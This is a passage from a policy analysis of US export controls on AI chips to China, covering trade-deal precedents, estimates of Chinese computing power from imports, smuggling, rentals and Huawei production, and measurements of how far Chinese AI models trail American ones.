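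ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecommunications equipment, is the best precedent for that last claim. In 2017 it admitted illegally sending American goods to Iran and agreed to pay a large penalty. BIS then found that ZTE had lied about disciplining the employees involved, and in April 2018 it barred American companies from supplying ZTE for seven years. This ban was a denial order, which punishes past violations and is harsher than an Entity List entry. Within weeks ZTE stopped its main operations because it could not run them without American parts.

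Trump announced on 13 May 2018 that he was working with Xi to get ZTE back into business, and the next day he linked the case to a larger trade deal. In June ZTE agreed to pay $1 billion and put a further $400 million in escrow. It also had to replace its board and accept BIS-chosen compliance monitors for ten years. BIS lifted the order in July.

These were substantial concessions, but they came from ZTE and concerned its own violations. BIS could have demanded them without involving the trade talks. The talks produced much less. China dropped an anti-dumping case against American sorghum that May, but by early July the two countries were imposing tariffs on each other's goods. Later that month the American chipmaker Qualcomm abandoned its $44 billion purchase of the Dutch company NXP because China had not approved it.

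The Huawei case is a weaker precedent for bargaining. BIS added the company to its Entity List in May 2019, days after trade talks broke down, and Trump soon suggested that Huawei could be part of a deal. When he and Xi agreed to restart the talks that June, he said that American companies could sell Huawei more goods. In the trade agreement of January 2020, China promised to buy an extra $200 billion of American goods and services over two years. Chad Bown, an economist at the Peterson Institute, later calculated that China had bought none of the extra $200 billion.

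The pandemic explains some of that shortfall, and the agreement did not mention Huawei, so it's hard to say what the relaxation achieved. Its drawback was clear, because Huawei used temporary licences and gaps in the original rules to stockpile chips until BIS tightened the restrictions in 2020.

The 2025 letters restricting sales of chip-design software are a better example of leverage. BIS imposed the restriction to get China to let more rare earths out, kept it for about five weeks and withdrew it once China had agreed to speed up export approvals. The short pause in new software sales did little lasting damage to either side. Three months later, however, China announced far broader rare-earth controls.

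In the truce, the United States got less for suspending the Affiliates Rule than it might seem. MOFCOM had presented its October controls partly as a response to that rule, so suspending both largely returned the two countries to where they had been in September 2025. The United States did gain some access to gallium and other minerals that China had restricted since 2024. But it also gave up tariffs and shipping measures in return, so there is no way to tell what suspending the rule achieved on its own.

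Neither government has announced any Chinese concession in return for the unpublished listings. Officials may reasonably have wanted only to avoid retaliation, but they seem to have overestimated the risk. When BIS finally listed seven companies, China extended a suspension the next day. A stronger response might well follow if BIS listed DeepSeek, which many in China see as a national champion, but probably not if it listed a few parts distributors over Russian drones. Listing the distributors would also give American suppliers information they lack.

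The precedents support bargaining over export controls only when a company can end a restriction by changing its conduct, or when both governments can withdraw recent measures at about the same time. Bargaining is a bad way to handle advanced AI chips, because chips delivered during a truce stay in China after it ends, while China can cut off minerals again with a single notice. American officials have often given up controls with lasting effects in exchange for promises that China could easily reverse.

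Congress may take some of these decisions away from trade negotiators. The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, so no president could offer them at a summit during that time. A general deadline for publishing approved listings would address the DeepSeek problem more directly than Ricketts' bill, which concerned only Megaspeed. Commerce could still ask for a delay during sensitive talks if it gave Congress its reasons.

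## What the controls have done to Chinese companies' access to computing power

Around the end of 2025, Chinese companies had access to AI computing power equivalent to about 2.8 million Nvidia H100 chips, according to *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an April 2026 article in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy. The article's 90 per cent range is 1.8 million to 4.8 million.

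A chip's H100-equivalent is its peak number of 8-bit operations per second divided by the H100's. A B200 counts as about 2.5 H100s and an H20 as 0.15. The unit leaves out memory speed and software, so it suits training better than inference.

| Source | H100-equivalents | 90 per cent range | Basis of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | Company filings and sales data |
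| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million | Simulation from reported cases |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million | Company reports and sales data |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1.8 million | Simulation from known data centres |

The table has no separate row for stockpiles because stockpiled chips count as imports, and most of the foreign memory that Chinese companies stockpiled has gone into Chinese-made chips.

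A second ChinaTalk analyst estimated how much computing power China would need to train and run its models, and reached roughly the same total before the two analysts compared results. The match is encouraging, but ChinaTalk is confident only of the order of magnitude. Federal Reserve staff (2026) treat counts of verified Chinese systems as lower bounds, because coverage is limited and China publishes little about its computing infrastructure.

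### Legal imports

Chinese customers bought about 198,000 A100s before the October 2022 controls. In the following year they bought about 121,000 A800s and 116,000 H800s, versions with slower links that Nvidia made for China. After BIS restricted those chips too, they bought about 1.5 million H20s before the United States stopped those sales in April 2025.

The H20 figures give a rough idea of how much the thresholds reduced what Chinese buyers got for their money. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), from a research group that tracks AI development, values the H20 purchases at almost $18 billion. At $30,000 each, that money would have bought 600,000 H100s. The H20s were equivalent to only 224,000 H100s, so buyers got a little over a third as much arithmetic per dollar.

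Nvidia might not have had 600,000 H100s to spare, since it was struggling to meet demand at the time. The H20's fast memory also makes it arguably better than the H100 at running trained models, so the controls limited Chinese companies much less in inference than in training. The controls hardly restricted them while they could buy the H800. One year's purchases of that chip provided more than half as much computing power as all the H20s.

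The H200s that Nvidia sold to China in the autumn of 2026 probably added about 80,000 H100-equivalents to these imports. The Council on Foreign Relations analysis *China's AI Chip Deficit* concludes that exports of three million H200s in 2026 would have given China more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. Three million H200s would also exceed ChinaTalk's estimate for all four sources combined.

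### How many chips smugglers have moved

Smugglers typically buy restricted chips through companies outside China, which send them to brokers or buyers in the country. The best-known estimates of the scale of this smuggling come from computer simulations that draw thousands of random values for each unknown, such as the number of sellers and the size of their orders.

*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, gives a median estimate of about 140,000 chips smuggled to China in 2024. Epoch AI later estimated the total through 2025 at 660,000 H100-equivalents. The table uses Epoch AI's comparison of the models, with 90 per cent ranges in brackets.

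| Estimate | Chips, 2024 | Chips, 2025 | H100-equivalents through 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | – | – |
| ChinaTalk | Uses the CNAS estimate | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

CNAS and Epoch AI have fairly similar chip counts, but their headline figures differ, partly because CNAS counts chips over one year while Epoch AI counts computing power over two. Epoch AI also assumes that about half the chips smuggled in 2025 were B200s or similar, each as powerful as several H20s or more than two H100s.

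Court cases and press investigations yield smaller totals. Epoch AI lists publicly alleged cases involving 157,000 diverted or missing chips, equivalent to 282,000 H100s. Two cases account for almost 90% of that computing power. In the larger one, American prosecutors accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of servers through a front company, though the indictment explicitly places only $510 million of them in China. In the other, Epoch AI counts 50,000 more chips in Megaspeed's reported imports than Nvidia found on site. A plea deal in a third case covers chips equivalent to 1,776 H100s.

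Counts based only on documents are smaller still. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit trade, found 56 restricted chips in Chinese university and research purchases over about six months. It also found 50 shipments, worth $13.4 million, that reached China or Hong Kong through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025. C4ADS counted only chips that the records named, and says its findings are almost certainly an underestimate.

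The gap between the known cases and the modelled totals depends mostly on how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch AI assumes that investigators and journalists have found between 10 and 80 per cent of it, with a median of 25 per cent. Suppose that chips worth 150,000 H100-equivalents in the known cases really reached China:

- At 80 per cent detection, the total is about 190,000.
- At 25 per cent, it is 600,000.
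- At 10 per cent, it is 1.5 million.

Epoch AI based its median partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, which are a reasonable starting point but not evidence about chips. The three estimates also share assumptions, so their agreement is weaker support than if they were independent. ChinaTalk started from CNAS's figure for 2024, and Epoch AI borrowed part of CNAS's method. A single new case can change the estimates substantially. ChinaTalk's median for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 H100-equivalents when the Supermicro charges became public.

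Trade statistics provide a separate check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* notes that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. At the value per H100-equivalent in the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion difference would represent about 180,000 H100-equivalents. Some of these servers may already be counted in the alleged cases, and trade records can disagree for innocent reasons. Still, the evidence makes a total in the hundreds of thousands likely, though it isn't precise enough to distinguish 300,000 from a million.

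### Enforcement and chips that report their location

BIS has few resources for finding smuggled chips. CNAS calculates that smugglers probably made about $140 million from three reported cases, more than double the agency's annual enforcement budget of $55 million. The White House asked Congress for $313 million for the whole of BIS in the 2026 financial year, up from $191 million.

The maximum civil fine for a reported $103 million order would be $206 million, twice the value of the sale and more than BIS's entire budget that year. Criminal violations carry up to 20 years in prison. But prosecutors have to reach the people responsible, and selling export-controlled chips inside China does not break Chinese law, so American investigators concentrate on suppliers and middlemen elsewhere. These cases can be slow. BIS had put a hold on Supermicro's shipments to the front company long before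 the charges became public.

The November 2026 licence requirement for five more countries gives officials another chance to stop suspicious sales, but also more applications to process. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) notes that BIS did not show how much extra licensing would reduce diversion compared with better enforcement of existing rules. CNAS proposes requiring sellers to notify BIS whenever a controlled chip is exported or changes owner, and paying whistleblowers a share of the fines that result from their reports.

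CNAS also wants chips to have a way to verify their location. One method is to measure how long a chip takes to reply to a server at a known location. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if a server in Singapore gets a reply within 2 milliseconds, the round trip is at most 400 kilometres and the chip is within 200 kilometres. A chip in Shenzhen, some 2,600 kilometres away, would need at least 26 milliseconds. A smuggler can delay the reply but can't make it arrive sooner, as long as the secret key identifying the chip stays inside it.

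The Chip Security Act, part of the House's defence bill, would require location verification for controlled chips. As introduced, it would also require exporters to tell BIS when they learn that a chip has left its authorised location. Officials would then find out about missing chips in weeks instead of years. An owner could still disconnect a chip so that it never responds to location checks, but BIS would know from the lack of response which seller and buyer to investigate.

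The proposal is good because it relies less on paperwork and foreign governments. It would do little about chips already in China that lack the feature. It also would not detect unlicensed rentals, because a chip in Malaysia that a Beijing company rents is still where its owner says it is.

### Chips rented abroad

Rented chips are the largest and least certain source of computing power in ChinaTalk's estimate. In its simulation, ChinaTalk assigns a range to each known project, then adds an allowance for undiscovered ones. The largest unknown is how much capacity Oracle provides to ByteDance in Johor. ChinaTalk asked the four major American cloud companies what share of their computing power serves Chinese companies, and none would say.

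Alibaba and ByteDance have reportedly trained models in South-East Asia. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies can use chips rented abroad for large training runs, because of the delay in communicating with China. But this delay should matter little, since chips in a training run mostly exchange results with one another inside the data centre. China's restrictions on sending user data abroad are a more likely obstacle.

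BIS's November 2026 threshold, equal to 759 H100s per data centre, threatens Chinese companies' access to capacity rented abroad, which is probably their main source of the newest Nvidia chips. The companies anticipated the risk. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026) reports that they were trying to rent more capacity abroad days before BIS announced the rule. After it took effect, Nvidia told partners in South-East Asia that it was temporarily suspending shipments, according to Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply*. Existing rentals can continue until February, so most of the effect has yet to appear.

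### Huawei's chips and the memory they need

Chinese chipmakers had supplied 904,000 H100-equivalents, by ChinaTalk's count. Huawei's Ascend processors account for about 700,000 of these, and Alibaba's chip unit, T-Head, is second with about 70,000.

In September 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Huawei had made 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025 and would make 1.5 million in 2026. Nvidia would make 5.9 million chips in 2026, and its chips are much faster. Measured in H100-equivalents, Huawei's output for 2026 comes to 880,000 and Nvidia's to 23 million, so Huawei's chips would provide less than 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia's.

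The main limit on Huawei's output is high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI worked out the 2026 figure from the memory available for each model:

| Ascend model | Chips in 2026 | Likely memory |
|---|---|---|
| 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably Chinese |
| 910C | 430,000 | Foreign stockpile, and memory smuggled in 2025 |
| 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese high-bandwidth memory |
| 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled high-bandwidth memory |

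About a third of these chips depend on foreign high-bandwidth memory. Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million units before the December 2024 controls took effect, enough for one to two million Ascend chips. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. If Huawei had only Chinese memory, it could make the equivalent of about a million Nvidia H100s in 2028, or 1 per cent of Nvidia's output.

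That forecast depends heavily on CXMT, China's leading memory maker. In Epoch AI's model, CXMT devotes 100,000 silicon wafers a month to high-bandwidth memory by the end of 2028, up from 5,000 at the end of 2025. If BIS published its reported listing of CXMT and cut off the company's American equipment and maintenance, Huawei would probably be affected too.

More memory alone would not be enough for Huawei to catch Nvidia. Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Chinese suppliers can provide to Huawei, and gets 2.7 times as much computing power from each gigabyte, for a total gap of nearly 200 times. It expects the memory gap to fall to 11 times by 2028, but the gap in computing power per gigabyte to grow to 9 times, so the total gap would still be about 100 times.

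Restrictions on chipmaking machines explain much of the difference in speed. SMIC, which makes Huawei's processors, has no extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, so it has to print fine patterns in several passes with older equipment. This slows production and raises costs. SMIC's best process fits about half as many transistors into a given area as the one TSMC uses for Nvidia's newest chips.

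SMIC can probably still make enough processors to match the available memory. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, puts SMIC's advanced capacity at 60,000 wafers a month in 2026 and finds that millions of Ascend processor dies would need at most 20,000 of those. For now, the equipment controls limit the speed of Huawei's chips more than the number it can make.

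Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950, has only about half the performance of an H100 on 8-bit arithmetic, while the earlier 910C has about 76% of an H100's performance. Huawei shrank the 950's processor dies, probably because large ones fail too often on SMIC's production lines. Many of the 910C's dies reportedly came from TSMC, through orders that export controls were meant to prevent.

Huawei tries to make up for slower chips by connecting more of them. Its data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, is one of the largest AI sites in China. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates that the site runs about 113,000 Ascend chips, or 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 36,000 to 141,000. Cottier and Bye counted the buildings' cooling units in satellite images to work out how much electricity the computers inside could use, then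 matched the buildings' opening dates to Huawei's chip sales.

That is about 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Colossus 2 has more computing power than all the Chinese-made chips in ChinaTalk's estimate. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that the Chinese site will reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028. The size of a single site doesn't show a country's total computing power, but it matters for the largest training runs, which are hard to split between distant data centres.

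Software is another obstacle. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but couldn't complete a training run, even with help from engineers Huawei sent, and went back to Nvidia. According to Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*, DeepSeek has since adapted its V4 model to Ascend and reportedly used the chips for some of the model's training, though it is unclear which stages. In December 2026 DeepSeek said that Ascend 950 chips already handled substantial live traffic for V4.1 Flash, TechNode reported. So Huawei's chips have become useful for inference sooner than for training, which fits Beijing's decision to let in some H200s for training only.

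### How the two countries compare

Estimates of China's share of the world's AI computing power range from about 5 to 15 per cent, mainly because they count different chips.

| Measure | Date | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power companies own, excluding smuggled and rented chips | End of 2025 | Over 70% for five companies | Just over 5% |
| Where computing power acquired since 2022 ended up, from trade and production data | October 2026 | 72% | About 10% |
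| All sources, including smuggled and rented chips | About the end of 2025 | – | About 14% |

The ownership figures come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), which covers chips from Nvidia, AMD and Huawei in China but not from smaller Chinese designers. Epoch AI also produced the figures based on trade data. The 14 per cent is ChinaTalk's 2.8 million H100-equivalents divided by a world total of about 20 million, of which Google owns about 5 million.

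Official Chinese figures measure computing power in operations per second. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao 2025) cites a total of 788 EFLOPS for June 2025, or 788 billion billion 16-bit operations a second. An H100 performs 989 trillion, so the total equals about 800,000 H100s. This is well below ChinaTalk's estimate of 1.8 million for chips inside China, but the official total is for an earlier date and may not include smuggled chips.

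Epoch AI finds that Chinese companies' share of owned computing power has fallen over time. The controls are an obvious cause, but American companies have also increased their spending enormously. This leaves American companies with a large lead on every measure, even if smuggling was near the top of its estimated range.

### What the Entity List adds to the chip rules

The general chip rules cause most of Chinese companies' shortage of Nvidia chips. These rules restrict both DeepSeek and Zhipu, although only Zhipu is on the Entity List. An AI developer that is listed mainly also loses access to ordinary American servers and licensed H200s.

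The Entity List matters more for companies that make chips. BIS listed Huawei in 2019 and effectively cut it off from TSMC the following year, two years before the first general AI chip rule. Huawei depends on SMIC because it lost access to TSMC. In 2023, designations under footnote 4 of the Entity List cut Biren and Moore Threads off from foreign factories, even for slower chips that the general rules don't restrict.

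Shipment figures are consistent with listing having reduced chip designers' sales, but don't prove that it did. By ChinaTalk's count, Biren had shipped about 12,000 AI chips and Moore Threads 25,000, compared with 470,000 for T-Head, which, unlike the other two, is not listed. But T-Head's parent, Alibaba, is a huge customer, and Cambricon shipped about 170,000 despite being listed since 2022.

Huawei's memory shortage has little to do with its place on the Entity List, because the December 2024 controls restrict high-bandwidth memory for any buyer in China. The rules on advanced chipmaking equipment also apply to unlisted factories. Removing Huawei from the list would make it easier for the company to order chips abroad, but these other controls would still limit production in China.

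### Whether the controls sped up Chinese chipmaking

The title of the Edge AI and Vision Alliance's *US Export Controls on AI Chips Boost Domestic Innovation in China* expresses a common criticism of the controls. Critics argue that a country cut off from foreign chips has to build its own, and that the controls gave Chinese chipmakers customers who would otherwise have bought from Nvidia.

But China's effort began well before 2022. The government set up a national chip investment fund (the Big Fund) in 2014 and launched a second round in 2019. Huawei announced its first Ascend chips and released CANN, its alternative to Nvidia's CUDA software, in 2018, a year before BIS listed the company. WireScreen's *GPU & AI Compute Intelligence* traces the ownership of Biren and Moore Threads to the Big Fund and provincial investment vehicles. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape*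 dates Chinese chip production to years before the current AI boom.

The controls changed the market for Chinese AI chips, though they did not create the industry. Bernstein analysts put Nvidia's share of China's AI chip market at 66 per cent in 2024 and expected it to fall to about 8 per cent in the coming years, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects 12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*. They attributed the fall to American restrictions and Chinese pressure to buy domestic chips. Epoch AI found that Huawei overtook Nvidia as China's leading source of new AI computing power after H20 sales stopped.

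More customers also help Huawei improve its software. When a Chinese AI company runs its models on Ascend, its engineers find faults that Huawei can fix, much as American AI companies have long done for Nvidia. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes Chinese chip software as poorly documented and prone to bugs, and predicts that developers will prefer Western chips when they can get them. The controls force some developers to work through those problems instead. This is the best evidence for the critics' argument, and Huawei could keep the benefit even if the controls ended.

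But customers do not help Huawei much if it can't make enough chips. IFP, a Washington think tank, argues that limits on chipmaking equipment prevent Chinese companies from meeting demand, and that Beijing would create a market for their chips even if American sales resumed. Shilov (2026) reports in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* that Huawei put foreign sales on hold because it couldn't satisfy buyers at home, which supports the first point. Beijing's limits on the H200 support the second.

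The critics are probably right about restrictions on finished chips, which gave Huawei more customers and a reason to improve its CANN software. Restrictions on memory and chipmaking machines instead limit how many chips Huawei can supply, and they matter more at present because it already has more orders than it can fill. If Chinese factories overcome those limits after 2028, the customers and software experience Huawei gained under the chip controls will become much more valuable.

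## What the controls have done to AI development in China

An AI company needs chips to train the models it releases, to run experiments on how to build the next ones, and to answer users. All three uses draw on the same supply. A Chinese company short of chips may therefore release a weaker model, release it later, or have a good model it can offer to only a few customers.

The final training run is often not an AI company's largest use of chips. DeepSeek priced the 2.8 million chip-hours behind V3 at $2 each, or about $5.6 million, excluding its earlier research and its experiments with architectures, algorithms and data. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, mostly on experiments and other work that never became a released model. A company that has enough chips for one V3 run but few failed ones has to choose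 safer designs and learns more slowly which ideas work.

Serving users brings in revenue but occupies chips for as long as the customers stay. Serving and training have also become less distinct. In reinforcement learning, developers have a model attempt huge numbers of tasks and reward it for success. Most of that work is generating answers, so a chip like the H20, with modest arithmetic speed but fast memory, can contribute.

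### How a shortage becomes a delay

Suppose that the leading developers quadruple the computing power of their training runs every year, and that better methods triple what each unit of it achieves. Both figures are close to Epoch AI's estimates for recent years. The leaders' effective computing power then grows twelvefold a year. A company that knows the same methods but has *k* times less computing power will reach the leaders' present level after a delay of:

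delay in years = ln *k* ÷ ln 12

| Shortfall in computing power | Delay |
|---|---|
| 2 times | 3.3 months |
| 4 times | 6.7 months |
| 10 times | 11.1 months |

On these assumptions, even a tenfold shortage of chips delays a company by less than a year, because the leaders are advancing so quickly. The delay stays the same as long as the shortage does, and grows only if the leaders add chips faster than their rivals. The calculation is crude because it assumes that companies know the same methods, and one that cannot run enough experiments probably will not. But it explains how Chinese companies can be very short of chips and only months behind.

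More efficient training is one of several things that can make the delay shorter than this. DeepSeek's V3 uses only about 6 per cent of its parameters for each token, and DeepSeek's engineers did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers. To cope with the H800's slow links, they set aside 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip to manage communication. But DeepSeek published these methods, and an American company that adopts them gets the same benefit from a larger stock of chips.

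Published research also saves Chinese companies from repeating one another's experiments. Moonshot built Kimi K2 on an architecture close to that of DeepSeek's V3, and Zhipu's GLM-5 uses a DeepSeek method for processing long texts with less computation. American companies accuse several Chinese ones of distillation, which lets a developer benefit from a rival's computing power as well as its ideas.

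Finally, a national shortage need not hold back the best-supplied laboratory. A cluster of 100,000 H100s would use less than 4 per cent of ChinaTalk's estimate of China's total computing power. If investors and officials give a few companies priority, those companies can stay close to the frontier while universities and smaller firms go without the chips they need. Comparing each country's best models would not reveal that effect.

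### How far behind the best Chinese models are

Most measurements of the gap between Chinese and American models are based on when an American model first reached the level of a new Chinese one. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses an index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. For each open-weight release, it counts the days from when a publicly available closed model first matched the release's score to when the weights became public. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 337, on 4 November, 64 days after Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level. By 3 December the gap had grown to 93 days, and the leading model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

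The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests AI models, borrows a method from school examinations. It treats each model as a student with an ability θ and each task as a question with a difficulty δ, and estimates both from the results:

probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

In its May 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek's V4 Pro, CAISI used results from 35 models on 16 benchmarks to score ability on a scale where 400 extra points mean ten times better odds of solving a task. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, which gives GPT-5.5 about 14 times better odds. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 per cent of the time. V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier.

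CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) applies a similar method to a model from Zhipu, which now trades as Z.AI. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into its own index and reports the results in *Open-weight models*.

Other studies, including Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* and *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), have measured only the ability to find and exploit software flaws. In December 2026, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* compared the two models on three new cyber ranges (simulated networks for practising attacks). Neither model completed the hardest range.

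| Measured by | Published | Chinese model | Skills | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | 2 months at release, 3 by December |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | Average for the best open-weight models since January | General | 4 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General | 6 months |
| CAISI | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | 8 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | 4 months |
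| AISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Cyber | 4–7 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6–7 months |
| AISI | December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Cyber | About 5 months |

A lag of a few months can mean a large gap in capability. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open models trail closed ones by 4.4 months, based on how long a task a model can complete. That length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models, so the best closed model can handle tasks about 74 per cent longer than the best open model can (2^(4.4 ÷ 5.5) ≈ 1.74). Mozilla favours open models, but its figure is close to Epoch AI's.

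### Why the measurements disagree

*How far behind is open-source AI?* uses Artificial Analysis scores and puts DeepSeek's V4 Pro 2.2 months behind, while CAISI puts it about eight months behind. The gap was about two months on the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to report.

Much of the difference comes from whether the test questions are public. Public questions can end up in a model's training data, and developers can tune their models to familiar kinds of task. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 benchmarks and found that open models were roughly 8 to 10 months behind on private ones but only 4 to 6 on public ones. CAISI has an unpublished test, PortBench, in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language. GPT-5.5 scored 78 per cent on it and V4 Pro 44 per cent. On a public mathematics test they scored 100 and 97 per cent, too close to the maximum for much difference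 to appear.

The size of the gap also depends on which skill is tested. British and American officials tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026 for the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). K3 scored 32.2 per cent overall, against an average of 76.2 per cent for the top American models, according to Shen (2026) in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. Yet on Raschka's general measure, K3 was only 95 days behind at release. Two months later Zhipu's GLM-5.3 was much better at cyberattacks. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, describe it as able to build complete attacks autonomously, as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could in the spring. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu and had an interest in drawing attention to GLM-5.3's weak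 safeguards, but overstating a rival's abilities would hardly help Anthropic sell Claude.

The choice of date has a smaller effect. Moonshot offered K3.1 Pro online on 23 October, 12 days before it published the weights. On Raschka's index, the model was 52 days behind when customers could first use it, and the gap grew by a day each day after that. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Some Chinese companies also keep their best models closed, so a gap between public models is only a proxy for the gap between the two countries.

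CAISI has a stake in the findings, because it belongs to the same department as BIS and its work on Chinese models comes from a presidential plan to secure American leadership in AI. But it chose its benchmarks for V4 Pro before it saw the results, and its four-month figure for GLM-5.2's cyber skills is at the low end of the published range. Private tests better predict how a model will handle unfamiliar work, so a gap of four to eight months is more credible than one of two or three.

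The trend in the gap is less clear than its size, and the evidence doesn't support a confident claim that Chinese companies are either catching up or falling further behind. AISI found that the gap in cyber capabilities had narrowed from a range of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, and by December thought it had stayed about the same. Epoch AI's estimate of the gap in general capabilities rose from about three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026. *How far behind are open models?* finds that the gap was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released its R1 model, while *How far behind is open-source AI?* finds that it peaked at nearly 10 months just before that and has been much smaller since.

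### What else could explain the gap

Amazon can buy any AI chip that Nvidia sells, and it designs its own. Its Ergo model was 175 days behind the frontier on Raschka's measure when Amazon released the weights on 1 December 2026, almost three times as far as K3.1 Pro had been. K3.1 Pro also beat Meta's new Muse Wonder on Artificial Analysis's main index, according to Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*. American companies with plenty of chips can evidently trail a Chinese company that is short of them, so a model's quality must depend on skilled researchers, good data and management as well as computing power.

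Nobody can attribute the whole gap between Moonshot and Anthropic to export controls. Chinese language models were behind American ones before October 2022, and American companies have since raised far more money. A small gap does not prove that the controls have failed either. Without them, Chinese companies might have caught up or taken the lead, but benchmarks cannot show this because they cannot test models that companies lacked the chips to train.

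The controls have also taken effect in stages. Chinese companies could buy H800s until October 2023 and H20s until April 2025, and could rent as many chips abroad as they could find until November 2026. Models from those years show what companies could do under incomplete controls. A sudden loss of supply that affected some companies more than others would be a better test of the controls' effect, and the November rule on rented computing may cause one.

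### Delays at Zhipu and Moonshot

The first reports of its effect came within a week. Zhipu had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November but missed the date, according to *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a Reuters report of 26 November in The Business Times. One person familiar with the matter said this was partly because American companies had become better at preventing distillation. Zhipu then hoped to finish training and release the model, which has roughly 3 trillion parameters, by the end of the year. The same person said the new computing restrictions could delay the release until the first quarter of 2027 or later.

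So the rule did not cause the missed November date, though it may lengthen the delay. The account also implies that Zhipu had been training on answers from other companies' models. Zhipu has not confirmed this and did not immediately respond to Reuters.

Moonshot usually leaves six months between major releases. People familiar with the company told Reuters that it expects the gap to grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. That would be the worst case, since BIS can still license rentals and small rentals need no licence.

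If each new Moonshot model starts three months behind, as K3 did, and the gap then grows by a day every day until the next one, the company is on average six months behind when releases are six months apart. If they are a year apart, the average is nine months and the gap reaches 15 months just before a release. Moonshot could reduce this lag by updating existing models, which takes much less computing power than training from scratch. K3.1 Pro, for example, is a further-trained version of K3 that came out three months after it. Zhipu likewise built GLM-5.4, released on 23 November, on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. Zhipu says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models three or four times the size.

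Reuters' sources were anonymous, and insiders at a company that has missed a deadline may prefer to blame US controls rather than their own engineers. Moonshot's forecast also helps anyone who wants to persuade American officials that the rule is working, or Chinese officials that the company needs help. But neither Zhipu nor Moonshot gains much from telling customers and investors that its next model will be late, so the reports are more believable than an official complaint.

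Chinese executives had described the shortage publicly before this. In the best-known example, Liang Wenfeng said in 2024 that DeepSeek lacked chips rather than money. At a conference in Beijing in January 2026, Justin Lin, then the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that serving customers took up most of his team's computing power, while OpenAI could devote a great deal to research. He put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the American leaders within three to five years at no more than 20 per cent. Tang Jie, Zhipu's founder, said at the same event that the gap might be widening.

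Researchers who want a larger budget have reason to stress the chip shortage, while companies with shareholders are tempted to play it down. In May 2025 Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors that the company had enough high-end chips to train several more generations of models. That November the company said it would spend less on equipment than planned because of the supply of AI chips. The second statement deserves more weight because it was unwelcome news for a company that wanted to look strong in AI.

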